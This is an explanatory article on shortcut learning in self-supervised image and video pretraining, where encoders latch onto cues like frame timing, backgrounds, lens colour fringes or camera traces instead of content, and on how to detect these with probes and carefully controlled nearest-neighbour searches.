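# Shortcut learning in self-supervised pretraining: when a model uses frame order instead of image content, and how to detect it

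## How a model learns from unlabelled frames, and what a shortcut is

Self-supervised pretraining trains a neural network on data that nobody has labelled. In supervised training, a person labels each picture ("dog", "traffic light") and the network learns to reproduce the labels. In self-supervised training, a program takes both the question and the answer from the data. For instance, it can shuffle the frames of a video and train the network to restore the original order, which is already known from the file. Researchers call such an exercise a pretext task, and they rarely want its answers for their own sake. They use it because it needs no human labels, which Le-Khac, Healy and Smeaton (2020) note in their review *Contrastive Representation Learning* take time and money and can carry the annotators' biases.

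The goal of pretraining is to produce a useful encoder, the part of the network that turns an image or clip into a list of numbers called an embedding. If pretraining goes well, images that show similar things get similar embeddings, and a small model trained later on a few labels can use the embeddings to identify objects, poses or actions. These are examples of content, meaning what the image shows and the user wants represented.

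After pretraining, engineers often discard the parts that produced answers to the pretext task and freeze the encoder, so that its weights no longer change. *A Controlled Study of Self-Supervised Image and Video Pretraining under Limited Resources* (2026) follows this routine and trains only light task-specific heads. For video, its frozen encoder processes each frame separately. *MJEPA* (2026), which introduces an encoder for sound and video, notes that many deployed systems also keep the encoder frozen. When the encoder is frozen, any property that pretraining left out of the embedding is missing for every later task.

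The simplest way to find out what an embedding holds is a linear probe, a simple linear model (in effect a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers) trained to predict one known property while the encoder stays frozen. A probe score means little without an untrained baseline, which is the same measurement on an encoder with random weights. In *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018) pretrained an encoder on speech and used a probe to identify which of 41 speech sounds occurred at each moment. The probe was 64.6% accurate on the pretrained encoder and 27.6% accurate on random weights, while random guessing would be right about 2% of the time. A probe for which of 251 people was speaking was 97.4% accurate on the pretrained encoder and 1.87% accurate on random weights. Pretraining therefore accounts for nearly all of the speaker score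 and more than half of the speech-sound score.

### Four kinds of training objective

In some pretext tasks, a program alters an image or video and the network predicts the change. The program might shuffle nine tiles cut from a picture or rotate the picture, and the network predicts the permutation or the angle. *A Survey on Self-supervised Learning* (2023) lists video versions in which the network predicts frame order, playback direction or playback speed. In *No More Shortcuts* (2023), the network has to find the frames that are out of place in an otherwise ordered clip. The designers hope that a network can solve the video tasks only by learning something about how people and objects move.

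Contrastive learning trains the encoder to pick out partners. For each input, the anchor, a program supplies one positive, whose embedding should end up close to the anchor's, and a number of negatives, whose embeddings should end up far from it. With photographs the positive pair usually consists of two differently cropped and recoloured versions of one picture. With video it can be two frames of the same clip, while the negatives come from other videos. The usual loss, InfoNCE, goes back to van den Oord and colleagues, who scored how well a summary of the past matched a stretch of the future. Dutta, Vyas and Roy (2026), in *From Alignment to Prediction*, give the form that is now common. For one anchor it reads

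$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z, z^{+})/\tau)}{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z, z^{+})/\tau) + \sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z, z_{j}^{-})/\tau)}$$

Here $z$ is the embedding of the anchor, $z^{+}$ is that of its positive, and $z_{1}^{-}$ to $z_{K}^{-}$ are those of the $K$ negatives. The function sim measures how similar two embeddings are, usually by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The temperature $\tau$ is a small positive number that controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. The fraction is the probability the model assigns to the positive among all $K+1$ candidates, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. With three negatives, a temperature of 0.1, and a similarity of 0.9 to the positive and 0.1 to each negative, the probability is 99.9% and the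 loss is about 0.001. If all four candidates are equally similar to the anchor, the probability is 25% and the loss is 1.39. The formula has no term for the property that makes an anchor and its positive alike, which matters a lot when the pairs are neighbouring frames.

Pretraining with pseudo-labels is ordinary classification, except that a program makes the labels. The program can cut an hour-long recording into sixty segments, number them, and train the network to predict which segment a frame comes from. It can also cluster the network's embeddings and use the cluster numbers as labels for the next round of training.

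The last family predicts embeddings. In a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, one encoder processes the visible part of the data and a second encoder processes the hidden part. A small predictor network then predicts the hidden part's embedding from the visible part's. The loss is the squared distance between the predicted embedding and the second encoder's output. The second encoder is typically a slowly updated copy of the first. *You Don't Need Strong Assumptions* (Daithankar, Gladstone and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method, which trains an image encoder and a motion encoder together so that the present frame's embedding plus the encoded motion equals the next frame's embedding. Because the network doesn't have to reconstruct pixels, it can leave out detail, and designers hope that it leaves out the unimportant detail.

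### Collapse

An encoder that is free to leave out information can leave out all of it, which is called collapse. The encoder outputs the same list of numbers for every input, and the predictor outputs that list too. Prediction is then perfect, as *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) notes, but the embedding is worthless. In *Three Necessary Principles for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning*, Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and Stathaki (2026) prove that a constant encoder reaches zero loss, the lowest possible value, when the objective only pulls matching embeddings together and predicts one from another. *T-REGS* (2025) describes a milder form, called dimensional collapse, in which the embeddings differ but fill only a few of the available dimensions.

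InfoNCE gives some protection against a constant encoder, because its output can identify the partner only at chance level, which gives a loss of $\log(K+1)$. Giakoumoglou and colleagues argue that this protection weakens as the embeddings grow alike, and they prefer an explicit penalty on embeddings that bunch together. JEPA designers have mostly relied on using a slowly updated copy of the encoder as the target encoder and blocking the training signal through it.

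With a shortcut, unlike with collapse, the embeddings vary from input to input and may fill many dimensions, but they vary with the wrong property. An engineer can detect collapse without looking at any images, by computing how widely the embeddings spread, but an encoder that records only the time of day also passes this test. Penalizing bunched embeddings would keep that encoder's embeddings for different times of day apart, but it wouldn't make the encoder record which objects are in the image.

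### Shortcuts, and why the loss does not show them

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. In its toy example, a network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are always in the other two corners. The network could solve the task by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by location, and it learned location. It did very well on new pictures made in the same way, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved to other corners.

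In pretraining, a cue is any property of the input that helps solve the pretext task, and a shortcut is a solution that scores well on that task by using a cue other than the intended content. As Geirhos and colleagues note, what counts as intended depends on the user. In *Automatic Shortcut Removal for Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, Minderer, Bachem and colleagues (2020) define shortcuts by the pretext task alone, as easily learned features that reveal its answer and let the network stop learning. They do so because nobody can list all later tasks in advance, and one of them might be detecting watermarks.

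They also added a shortcut deliberately to measure how much it harms learning. For the pretext task, they rotated small photographs by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and trained the network to name the angle, on the theory that it has to recognise a horse to tell that the horse is upside down. Then they drew a tiny arrow in a corner of every picture. Because the arrow turns with the picture, the network can read the angle from it without recognising the object. A linear probe for the ten object categories scored 81.8% after pretraining on clean pictures and 17.8% on pictures with the arrow, compared with 10% for guessing.

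The training loss alone would not have revealed the shortcut. The loss compares the network's answers with the correct ones, so two networks that give the same answers get the same loss, whatever cue they used. New pictures from the same source don't help, because they contain the arrow too. Only data in which the arrow and the image content don't indicate the same answer can show which one a network uses.

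Rabby and Auer (2026), in *When Graph-JEPA Learns the Wrong Thing*, prove a strict version of this for a JEPA on text. They used a program to split each of 57,903 scientific articles into parts such as method, result and claim, then trained the network to predict the embedding of a hidden part from the others. The loss can reach zero whether the encoder records only the type of the hidden part ("a method") or also records which article it belongs to. The trained model recorded only the type. It performed at chance in a search for the right article, although a plain average of the visible parts' input features held nearly all the information needed. Neither a linear probe for the research field nor a count of the dimensions in use had revealed the problem. This failure is close to collapse, because the embeddings bunch together within each type, though the types stay apart.

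A model can learn a shortcut that nobody deliberately put in its training data. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) traced which pixels made two embeddings similar in CLIP, an encoder trained to match images with captions. For two photographs of garbage trucks, a text logo in the lower left corner contributed to the similarity. When the researchers put a logo on every truck picture, the accuracy of a truck classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. SimCLR and Barlow Twins, which are trained on images alone with contrast- or similarity-based objectives, relied on the truck itself in the same photographs. Both the training objective and the data therefore influenced which cue the encoder used.

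### Three facts about time

An encoder trained on video can also use time as a cue, and it can pick up three separate facts about it. Temporal adjacency means that the camera recorded two frames close together in time. Position is where a frame falls in the recording, such as eleven minutes in. Direction is whether time runs forward or backward, which distinguishes a cup falling off a table from one rising back onto it.

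Position is the most informative, because the positions of two frames determine whether they are neighbours and which came first. Adjacency is less informative, because a full list of neighbours gives the sequence of frames but not its direction. *Made to Order* (Yang, Xie and Zisserman, 2024) trains a network to put shuffled frames in order. Since many changes look just as plausible backwards, the loss accepts either the true order or its exact reverse.

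Detecting direction requires at least two frames, but an encoder that processes frames one at a time can still put information into each embedding that lets a later comparison recover adjacency and position. The simplest such information is the background. Two frames with the same wall and the same window probably come from the same clip and, if the camera drifts, from nearby moments in it. A background is a slow feature, a property that changes little from one frame to the next. Van den Oord and colleagues hoped that predicting further into the future would favour slow features, such as the objects in images, but a wall changes more slowly than most objects. *SemanticMoments* (2026) states more generally that self-supervised video objectives often make constant appearance the simplest way to lower the loss.

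Outdoor light can reveal where a frame falls in a sequence, because brightness, hue and shadows change with the hour. Shatwell, Dave and colleagues (2025) observe in *GT-Loc* that pictures from adjacent times often look nearly identical, so appearance changes smoothly with the time of day. In *What Time Tells Us?*, Lin, Hu and Jiao (2025) trained a model to predict the hour from a single photograph. It chose the correct hour out of 24 in 20.6% of cases, compared with about 4% for random guessing. Because they trained it on timestamps, the result shows only that the pixels contain this information, not whether a given pretext task would lead a model to learn it.

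An on-screen clock directly shows where a frame falls in a sequence. Yang and colleagues used 260 outdoor scenes from fixed cameras with a clock in view, and trained a network on sets of four frames about an hour apart. On unseen scenes, it picked the correct order out of 24 possible orders in 55.0% of cases. A separate network, trained on time-lapse scenes chosen because they had no such absolute cue, did so in 61.8%. The test sets were small (20 and 50 sequences) and the footage differed, so these results can't show which kind of cue is more useful, but they suggest that a network could often still order the frames if the clock were painted over.

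### The clock example

If four fixed cameras film a harbour, a kitchen, a street crossing and a car park through the same day, with the time printed in a corner of each frame, an encoder that reads only the printed time can do well on most of the objectives above. It can sort shuffled frames, identify the time segment, and predict the next embedding, since 14:06 follows 14:05. In contrastive learning, it can also find the neighbouring frame unless a negative comes from another camera at the same minute. In that case, a little information about the background would be enough to tell the frames apart.

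You can tell such an encoder from a useful one by looking at a frame's nearest neighbours, the frames whose embeddings are closest to its own. Suppose the frame shows the harbour at 14:05 with a ferry at the quay. An encoder that represents content returns other frames with a ferry at the quay, perhaps from 09:30 and 17:40. One that represents the time returns the kitchen at 14:05, the crossing at 14:05 and the car park at 14:06. One that represents the background returns the harbour at any hour, with or without a ferry. The harbour at 14:04 would rank near the top for all three encoders, so it doesn't help tell them apart.

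Lin and colleagues ran a search of this kind on real photographs, with 48 queries and a collection of 13,043 images. The images CLIP retrieved were taken geographically closest to the query. The encoder they trained on timestamps retrieved more images taken at a similar time of day.

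## Patch position read from lens colour errors

Ten years earlier, a similar search had exposed an unexpected shortcut in an encoder trained on still photographs. In *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015) gave a network two square patches cut from one photograph. The second patch came from one of the eight positions around the first (above, below, left, right or diagonal), and the network had to name the position. Random guessing is right 12.5% of the time. If one patch shows a cat's eye and the other an ear, anyone who recognises the cat can place the ear above the eye. The researchers hoped that the network would likewise have to learn about objects and their parts.

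Both patches come from the same photograph to avoid a shortcut. A simpler task would be to decide whether a patch belongs in a picture or comes from a different one, but a network could do that by comparing lighting and colour.

The network has two branches with shared weights, so each patch passes through the same encoder separately. Only the last two layers receive both embeddings, and they output a probability for each of the eight positions. Doersch and colleagues wanted an embedding of each patch that they could compare across photographs, and they expected most of the recognition to happen in the encoder because two layers can't do much of it. But the design doesn't limit what the encoder records about a patch, which can include where in the photograph the patch was.

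The researchers did foresee that the network might match textures or outlines across the border between two patches, so they left a gap of 48 pixels between patches that were 96 pixels wide. Because the network could still follow a long straight line across the gap, they also moved each patch at random by up to 7 pixels in each direction.

### How a lens reveals position

Glass bends light of different colours by different amounts, so a simple lens projects the red, green and blue parts of a scene at slightly different sizes. This error is called transverse chromatic aberration. Van Hoorick and Vondrick (2020) explain in *Dissecting Image Crops* that lens makers commonly combine two pieces of glass so that two colours, such as red and blue, line up, which leaves the green image slightly smaller. The error varies in size between cameras, and many modern lenses and image-processing programs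 correct it almost completely.

At the centre of the picture, the red, green and blue copies of an edge coincide. Elsewhere, the green copy lies a little closer to the centre than the other two, and the shift grows towards the corners. Near the top left corner, for example, green shifts down and to the right. Because red and blue together make magenta, the shift produces thin green and magenta fringes along edges, usually too faint for people to notice. The direction and size of the shift indicate which way the centre lies and how far away it is.

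An encoder that picks up both can work out roughly where on the lens each patch was. If it places one patch 30% of the way across the picture and the other 55% of the way across, at the same height, it can tell that the second is on the right, whatever the two patches show. The gap between patches doesn't prevent this, because the fringes are inside each patch. A jitter of 7 pixels has little effect, because it is small compared with the 144-pixel spacing of neighbouring patches.

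### From suspicion to confirmation

Doersch and colleagues noticed the problem in early nearest-neighbour searches. For some patches, the nearest neighbours came from the same location in the image regardless of content, and had similar colour fringes. The pattern was easier to spot than it would be in video, where near-duplicate frames can fill the list of neighbours.

To check, they trained a separate network to predict a patch's horizontal and vertical coordinates from the patch alone. Its overall accuracy was not very high, but on the best 10% of images its root-mean-square error was 0.255, compared with 0.371 for always guessing the centre. Removing the green–magenta differences from the patches raised the error on the best 10% to 0.321, eliminating more than half of the network's advantage over guessing the centre. Any predictor looks better when judged on its best 10% of images, so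 I would put more weight on this rise than on the comparison with guessing.

The coordinate network shows that patches contain position information and that colour carries much of it. But the researchers trained that network to find position, so it can't show what the original encoder had learned. The neighbour lists came from the original encoder, but they don't show which property of the pixels it used. A linear probe for position on the frozen encoder would have connected the two findings more directly.

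Van Hoorick and Vondrick later trained a network on about 700,000 Flickr photographs to predict which cell of a 16-cell grid a patch came from. It was right about 21% of the time, compared with 6% for guessing, and did best on patches with many edges. Shrinking the green channel of the test photographs slightly towards the centre made the network considerably more accurate, which is strong evidence that it used the green shift. Turning the test photographs grey reduced its accuracy only to 15%, so other cues also reveal position. These probably include the darkening of pictures towards the corners and photographers' habits of holding the camera upright and putting people in the middle.

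Their network also learned a shortcut from the training procedure. When every patch in a training batch came from the same cell, accuracy was unnaturally high in training but not in validation. They suspected a layer that normalises each patch using statistics from the whole batch, and the effect disappeared when they mixed patches from different cells in each batch. Comparing training and validation accuracy revealed this shortcut because it was available only during training, whereas colour fringes also appear in validation images.

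### Removing the colour cue

Doersch and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, colour projection, removes the green–magenta component of every pixel. They wrote the green–magenta direction as $a = [-1, 2, -1]$, in the order red, green, blue, and multiplied each pixel's colour by the matrix

$$B = I - \frac{a^{T}a}{aa^{T}}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a colour unchanged. A pure green pixel, $(0, 1, 0)$, becomes $(1/3, 1/3, 1/3)$, and a magenta one, $(1, 0, 1)$, becomes $(2/3, 2/3, 2/3)$. Both are now grey, so the fringes differ only in brightness, while differences between red and blue survive.

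The other remedy, colour dropping, keeps one randomly chosen colour channel of each patch and replaces the other two with faint noise. With only one channel left, the model cannot measure the shift between channels.

Both versions produced useful encoders. On Pascal VOC 2007, a standard test of finding objects in photographs, the network scored 45.7% after pretraining with projection and 46.3% with colour dropping, compared with 39.8% without pretraining. A network pretrained on human labels scored 54.2%. Without a score for pretraining with the colours left alone, we can't tell from these results how much damage the shortcut did.

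Minderer and colleagues repeated their rotation experiment with shifted colour channels instead of the planted arrow, so that the direction of the shift revealed the angle. The linear probe's accuracy on object categories fell from 81.8% to 19.3%, almost as low as with the arrow. Natural fringes are a less reliable cue than a shift planted in every picture, and probably do less harm.

Colour is also part of the image content, so removing it can harm the encoder. Noroozi, Pirsiavash and Favaro (2017), in *Representation Learning by Learning to Count*, found the same cue in a task that compares a shrunken picture with its tiles. Training on grey pictures 67% of the time improved the encoder, but removing all colour made it worse on later tasks. Mundhenk, Ho and Chen (2017), in *Improvements to context based self-supervised learning*, blurred the colour but kept brightness sharp, which weakens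 thin fringes and preserves larger areas of colour. Doersch and Zisserman (2017), in *Multi-task Self-Supervised Visual Learning*, combined several pretext tasks and looked for alternatives to colour dropping that would conflict less with the other tasks.

### Comparing neighbours with an untrained network

After adding colour dropping, Doersch and colleagues repeated their search for the neighbours of randomly sampled patches. They also ran it with AlexNet, a network trained on human-labelled photos from ImageNet, and with their own architecture at random weights. Their encoder's neighbours often matched AlexNet's in content. For a car wheel, AlexNet returned only wheels, but many faced a different way from the query. The encoder trained on patch pairs captured the pose better. For other patches, AlexNet did better.

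In a few cases, the untrained network also returned good matches. This can happen because two patches with similar pixels often get similar embeddings even from random weights. Good matches from a trained network are therefore evidence of learning only if the untrained network's matches are worse. The researchers showed selected examples and did not report how often each network did best, so the comparison can't show how much training helped.

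The results in "Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction" also complicate the original idea that the network must recognise objects to do the pretext task. The network named the right position for 38.4% of patch pairs, about as often as people did. The researchers expected higher accuracy for patches inside objects, but it was essentially the same at 39.2%, though it reached 45.6% on cars. The encoder had learned about objects, but it was almost as sensitive to the layout of everything else.

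### Training a network to remove shortcuts

Finding the fringes took luck, and removing them took a remedy designed by hand. Minderer and colleagues tried to automate the removal. They placed a small network in front of the encoder that makes slight changes to each picture. They call it a lens, though it is software and has no connection with the camera's glass. The encoder learns to solve the pretext task on the changed pictures while the lens learns to make the task harder. For a picture $x$ with correct answer $y$, the lens $L$ minimises

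$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{lens}} = -\ell(F(L(x)), y) + \lambda \lVert x - L(x) \rVert^{2}$$

Here $F$ is the network that solves the pretext task and $\ell$ is its loss, which $F$ is trained to lower and the lens is trained to raise. The last term is the squared change in the pixels, which penalizes the lens for changing the picture and so keeps it from blanking the picture out. The positive number $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty. When $\lambda$ is large, the lens can alter only the features that matter most to the pretext task.

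The method assumes that the lens can easily remove features that the encoder can easily use. That held for the planted shortcuts. With the lens, probe accuracy rose to 76.8% for the arrow and 73.5% for the colour shift, not far below the score on clean pictures.

Gains on ordinary photographs were much smaller, partly because the comparison networks already had the hand-made remedies. For patch position, accuracy on ImageNet's categories rose from 40.2% to 42.1%. A standard method without a lens, which perturbs each picture to raise the loss, reached 41.9%, so most of the gain may come from harder training pictures in general. The lens is more persuasive as a diagnostic tool, because comparing pictures before and after it shows what it changed. For patch position, the most prominent changes were to colour fringes at sharp edges, which nobody had programmed it to change.

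Some features that make the pretraining task easy are also content that a later task might need. In the rotation task, the lens network altered dogs' eyes and noses first, because they make it easy to tell which way up a picture is. To avoid losing such features, Minderer and colleagues trained most of their encoders on both original and altered pictures, and joined the embeddings of the two versions for later use. This also preserves unwanted cues.

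Some other easily used features are hard to remove. Removing a slight tint from the whole picture changes every pixel, which the squared-change term penalises heavily, so the researchers still had to standardise colours by hand. A fixed background in a video would presumably be hard to remove for the same reason, since it fills most of the frame.

With SimCLR, the contrastive method, the lens lowered ImageNet accuracy at every setting tested. It mostly blurred pictures and weakened their colours, which SimCLR's own training already does. On a benchmark of 19 other tasks, the average score rose from 48.8% to 51.5%, although the score on the natural-photograph tasks fell slightly. Whether the lens had removed a shortcut or useful information therefore depended on the later task.

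### Camera traces in newer encoders

Predicting patch position has since become a "relatively unpopular branch" of self-supervised learning, according to *Position Prediction Self-Supervised Learning for Multimodal Satellite Imagery Semantic Segmentation* (2025), which applies a newer version of it to satellite images. Newer versions can have shortcuts too. *Energy-Inspired Self-Supervised Pretraining for Vision Models* (2023) describes a patch-sorting task that a network can solve almost perfectly from patterns at the patches' edges, unless random masking hides those patterns.

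Encoders that were never trained to predict position also pick up traces of the camera. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) examined 47 encoders. For one version of CLIP, 70.0% of a photograph's ten nearest neighbours came from the same type of camera (smartphone or not), compared with 54.1% for DINOv2, a self-supervised encoder. The researchers then covered 95% of each photograph to hide nearly all the content, and trained linear classifiers to identify the camera's manufacturer from the embedding. Accuracy was above 20% for every encoder trained on images and captions, compared with 11% expected from guessing.

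They also tested whether the traces affect searches for content, using 730 pairs of photographs of the same scene, one taken with a smartphone and the other with an older digital camera. Given one photograph, the encoder had to find its partner. An encoder that was nearly perfect when the wrong answers came from the other type of camera could fall below 85% when they came from the same type as the given photograph.

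To find the cause, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, recompressed ImageNet's photographs so that each category tended to have its own JPEG setting, then trained classifiers on them. The more strongly category and setting were linked, the more accurately a probe could read the setting from the embeddings, and strong links made the classifiers worse at recognising objects in the original photographs. In a separate experiment with unaltered photographs, training with a combination of colour changes, blurring and conversion to grey greatly reduced the traces. DINOv2's training includes all three, which helps explain its lower sensitivity. Self-supervised encoders can still learn these traces, because two crops of one photograph share its camera and compression, and an encoder can use the traces to match them. Two frames of one video usually share a camera and compression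 too.

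## Checking frame order, and the near-duplicate problem in nearest-neighbour search

Nearest-neighbour search, which exposed the lens cue, is harder to interpret in video because the frames just before and after the query can fill the list of neighbours regardless of what the encoder has learned. Misra, Zitnick and Hebert (2016) ran into this problem in *Shuffle and Learn* with an encoder they had trained to check the order of video frames.

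### Three frames, in order or not

Their network receives three frames from one video and predicts whether they are in the right order. Two frames would often be ambiguous. A picture of a cup on a table and another of the cup in someone's hand could show the person picking it up or putting it down. With three frames, the network checks whether the second belongs between the other two, so the true order and its exact reverse both count as correct. Repeated movements, such as a child swinging, can still be ambiguous.

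To make the examples, a program picks five frames, a to e, in recording order from a short stretch of video. The correct triple is (b, c, d). The incorrect triples are (b, a, d) and (b, e, d), where the middle frame was recorded before or after the other two. The program also adds the reverse of each triple.

Correct and incorrect triples therefore have the same outer frames and differ only in the middle one. If the program had instead made an incorrect triple by shuffling b, c, d into b, d, c, the outer frames would have been b and c, which are closer together in time than b and d. The network could then have classified triples by how similar their outer frames look, without using the middle frame.

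The program favours stretches with a lot of motion, because a and c look the same when nothing moves, which makes the correct answer arbitrary. It measures motion by optical flow, an estimate of how far each part of the image shifts between frames. It also rejects examples in which the pixels of c are too similar to those of a or e. But optical flow also registers camera movement, so a slow pan across an empty room can count as high motion, and the background alone then shows which frame belongs in the middle.

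Each frame passes separately through the same encoder, and a final linear layer receives the three embeddings side by side. Misra and colleagues argue that the network has to reason about how people move. The final layer, as they describe it, makes this doubtful. A linear layer computes a score of the form

$$s = w_{1} \cdot z_{1} + w_{2} \cdot z_{2} + w_{3} \cdot z_{3} + k$$

where $z_{1}$, $z_{2}$ and $z_{3}$ are the embeddings of the three frames, and the weights $w_{1}$ to $w_{3}$ and the constant $k$ are fixed after training. Replacing c with a in the middle changes the score by $w_{2} \cdot (z_{a} - z_{c})$, whatever the outer frames show. A strictly linear layer therefore can't check whether the middle frame lies between the other two. It can only learn what frames from the middle of a high-motion stretch tend to look like. A typical mid-action pose would be one such cue, and motion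 blur might be another.

### Order accuracy and action recognition

The researchers pretrained on UCF101, a collection of 13,320 YouTube clips of 101 human actions that Soomro, Zamir and Shah introduced in *UCF101* (2012). They sampled about 900,000 triples without using the action labels. Afterwards they trained the whole network further on the labels and measured how well it recognised actions in test clips. They did this for three ways of spacing the five frames:

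| Largest gap between b and d | Smallest gap from a to b and from d to e | Order accuracy | Action accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 frames | 15 frames | 60.2% | 47.2% |
| 60 frames | 15 frames | 72.1% | 50.9% |
| 60 frames | 60 frames | 64.3% | 49.1% |

The two accuracies rise and fall together, and Misra and colleagues conclude that they are correlated. But there are only three settings, and they differ in more than difficulty. The third requires a stretch of more than 120 frames, while the average UCF101 clip has about 180, so it also limits which clips can supply examples.

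A second experiment weakens the pattern. The researchers kept the spacing of the best setting and varied the share of incorrect triples in training. With 65% incorrect triples, order accuracy was 68.5%, 8.3 points higher than in the first row of the table, but action accuracy was 45.5%, 1.7 points lower. With equal numbers of correct and incorrect triples, order accuracy was 52.1% and action accuracy was 38.1%, slightly below the 39.1% of a network trained on the action labels alone.

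Order accuracy is thus a rough guide to which settings are worth trying. It can't show which cue the network uses, because a shortcut could raise both order accuracy and action-recognition accuracy. Many actions usually happen in particular places (breaststroke in a pool, billiards at a table), so an encoder that relies on the background would do fairly well on action labels. The order scores are also hard to compare with guessing. A network that always outputs "incorrect" scores 75% if three quarters of the test triples are incorrect, and 50% if half are.

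The choice of pretraining task affected accuracy more than the spacing between frames. Misra and colleagues also trained a network to decide whether two frames lay within 30 frames of each other. It reached 42.3% accuracy on action recognition, only about three points better than no pretraining. Pretraining on the order of two frames gave 44.1%, compared with 50.9% for three frames.

### Near-duplicates from the same recording

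To see what their encoder had learned, Misra and colleagues chose query frames and searched the other clips in UCF101 for the frames with the closest embeddings. They ran the same search with an encoder trained on ImageNet's human labels and with a randomly initialised one. The top results were near-duplicates of the query, even though they came from different clips. The randomly initialised encoder retrieved them too, so retrieving them was not evidence that an encoder had learned anything.

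The duplicates came from how Soomro and colleagues built the collection. Each action has 25 groups of four to seven clips, and the clips in a group share features such as the background or the actors. According to the University of Central Florida's *UCF101* web page, the clips in a group come from one long video. Removing the query's clip therefore leaves three to six others from the same recording. These make up less than 0.05% of the collection, but they filled the top of the list.

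Misra and colleagues then filtered out results whose pixels differed too little from the query's. The encoders showed informative differences only after this filtering. The ImageNet encoder returned similar scenes, while the encoder trained on frame order returned people in similar poses.

A pixel filter is an imperfect substitute for excluding the source video. If the camera has moved a little, two frames of the same person in the same room can differ in most pixels and pass the filter. UCF101 file names include the group number, so a search could exclude the whole group instead.

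The pose results are stronger evidence than the retrieved pictures. The researchers trained networks to locate seven points on the upper body in film stills. The networks placed 74.5% of the points correctly when they started from random weights, 78.8% from an encoder trained on UCF101's action labels, 84.7% from the frame-order encoder and 85.8% from the ImageNet encoder. Pretraining on frame order therefore produced features that help locate body parts, but the networks were trained further on labelled poses, so the scores don't measure the frozen embeddings.

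Later retrieval tests on UCF101 usually avoid the duplicates. *PredNext* (2025), for example, takes queries from the official test clips and searches only the training clips. The official splits never divide a group, as *Review of Action Recognition and Detection Methods* (2016) explains, so the search excludes the query's source video. The score is the share of queries with at least one clip of the same action among the first 1, 5, 10 or 20 results. An encoder can still raise this score by matching scenes, such as two swimming pools, instead of actions.

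### Choosing an exclusion window

If the query's own video stays in the collection, the search needs an exclusion window, a span of time around the query frame from which it may not return neighbours. The idea comes from time-series analysis, where it is called the Theiler window. *Nonlinear Methods for Analyzing Pose in Behavioral Research* (2026) uses it to find moments when a moving body returns to an earlier pose. Movement is continuous, so successive measurements are nearly always close and would count as returns without the window.

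A guide from the Max Planck Institute for the Physics of Complex Systems recommends a generous window. A common rule of thumb is to make the window as long as the signal's autocorrelation (its similarity to a delayed copy of itself) takes to fade, but according to the guide this can be too short. *Practical implementation of nonlinear time series methods* suggests plotting the distance between two points against the time between them. For video, one can plot the average similarity of two embeddings against the number of frames between them, and set the window where the curve levels off.

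With a fixed camera, the curve may level off far above the similarity of frames from different videos, because the background never changes. Then no window shorter than the video solves the problem. The guide describes a similar case, where the window would have to be about as long as the whole series, and advises giving up the estimate. In a collection of many videos, a better option is to remove the source video entirely.

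Removing near-duplicates isn't right for every question. *SeeSE3* (Chen, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether views from nearby camera positions in a motionless scene have similar embeddings, so the correct neighbours had to come from the same scene. It compared frames at short and long steps through the video and included raw pixels as a baseline. At short steps, embeddings can agree with camera positions because the frames share pixels, so a score from short steps alone would have given little evidence about whether an encoder represents space. At long steps, encoders trained explicitly on geometry did best, and video encoders such as VideoMAEv2 struggled.

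### A counted test

A more reliable search uses query frames chosen at random before anyone has seen a result, and runs twice. The first run excludes only the frames of the query's video that fall inside the exclusion window. The share of neighbours from that video measures how strongly the embeddings group frames by recording. The second run excludes the whole source video, including any other clips cut from it. The share of neighbours with the same content as the query shows whether the encoder can match content across recordings.

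Both runs should be repeated on raw pixels and on an untrained encoder of the same architecture, with identical queries and exclusions. The pixel comparison shows how much of the result plain visual similarity can explain.

An example test set has 50 videos of 200 frames each, with five videos for each of ten actions. A query frame has 9,999 possible neighbours, and 199 of them are in its own video, so about 2% of neighbours would come from that video by chance. Excluding the 25 frames on either side of the query lowers this to about 1.5%. If the whole source video is excluded, 800 of the remaining 9,800 frames, or 8.2%, show the query's action. Ten queries from each video and ten neighbours for each query give 5,000 neighbours to count.

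The results below are invented. Each row stands for a different collection of this size, and the own-video figures use the 25-frame window.

| Invented result | Own video: trained | Own video: untrained | Own video: raw pixels | Same action, source video removed: trained | Same action, source video removed: untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cameras | 92% | 90% | 91% | 45% | 10% |
| Moving cameras, encoder A | 85% | 12% | 10% | 9% | 9% |
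| Moving cameras, encoder B | 4% | 3% | 3% | 60% | 14% |

With fixed cameras, 92% of the trained encoder's nearest neighbours come from the query's own video, but so do 90% of the untrained encoder's. The frames of each video are so alike that almost any encoder groups them, so this share can't be used to judge what the encoder learned in training, including whether it learned a shortcut. The difference between the encoders appears only after removing frames from the query's own video, when 45% of the trained encoder's neighbours show the right action. Misra and colleagues had a similar result.

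Encoder A learned to group frames by recording, since neither the untrained encoder nor the pixels come near 85%. It may be using the wall colour, the camera's compression or the actor's clothes. The 85% alone is not enough to tell whether this is a shortcut, because frames of one video also share their content. The second run is much stronger evidence of a shortcut, because with the source video removed, encoder A finds the right action no more often than the untrained encoder does.

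Encoder B hardly favours the query's own video, and most of its neighbours in other videos show the same action. This is the best of the three results for an encoder meant to represent actions. The encoder would still need to be checked for reliance on settings that go with particular actions.

Queries from one video resemble each other and often have neighbours in common, so the 5,000 neighbours are not independent observations. An error estimate should therefore treat the 50 videos as the units, for example by recomputing the shares many times on random resamples of whole videos.

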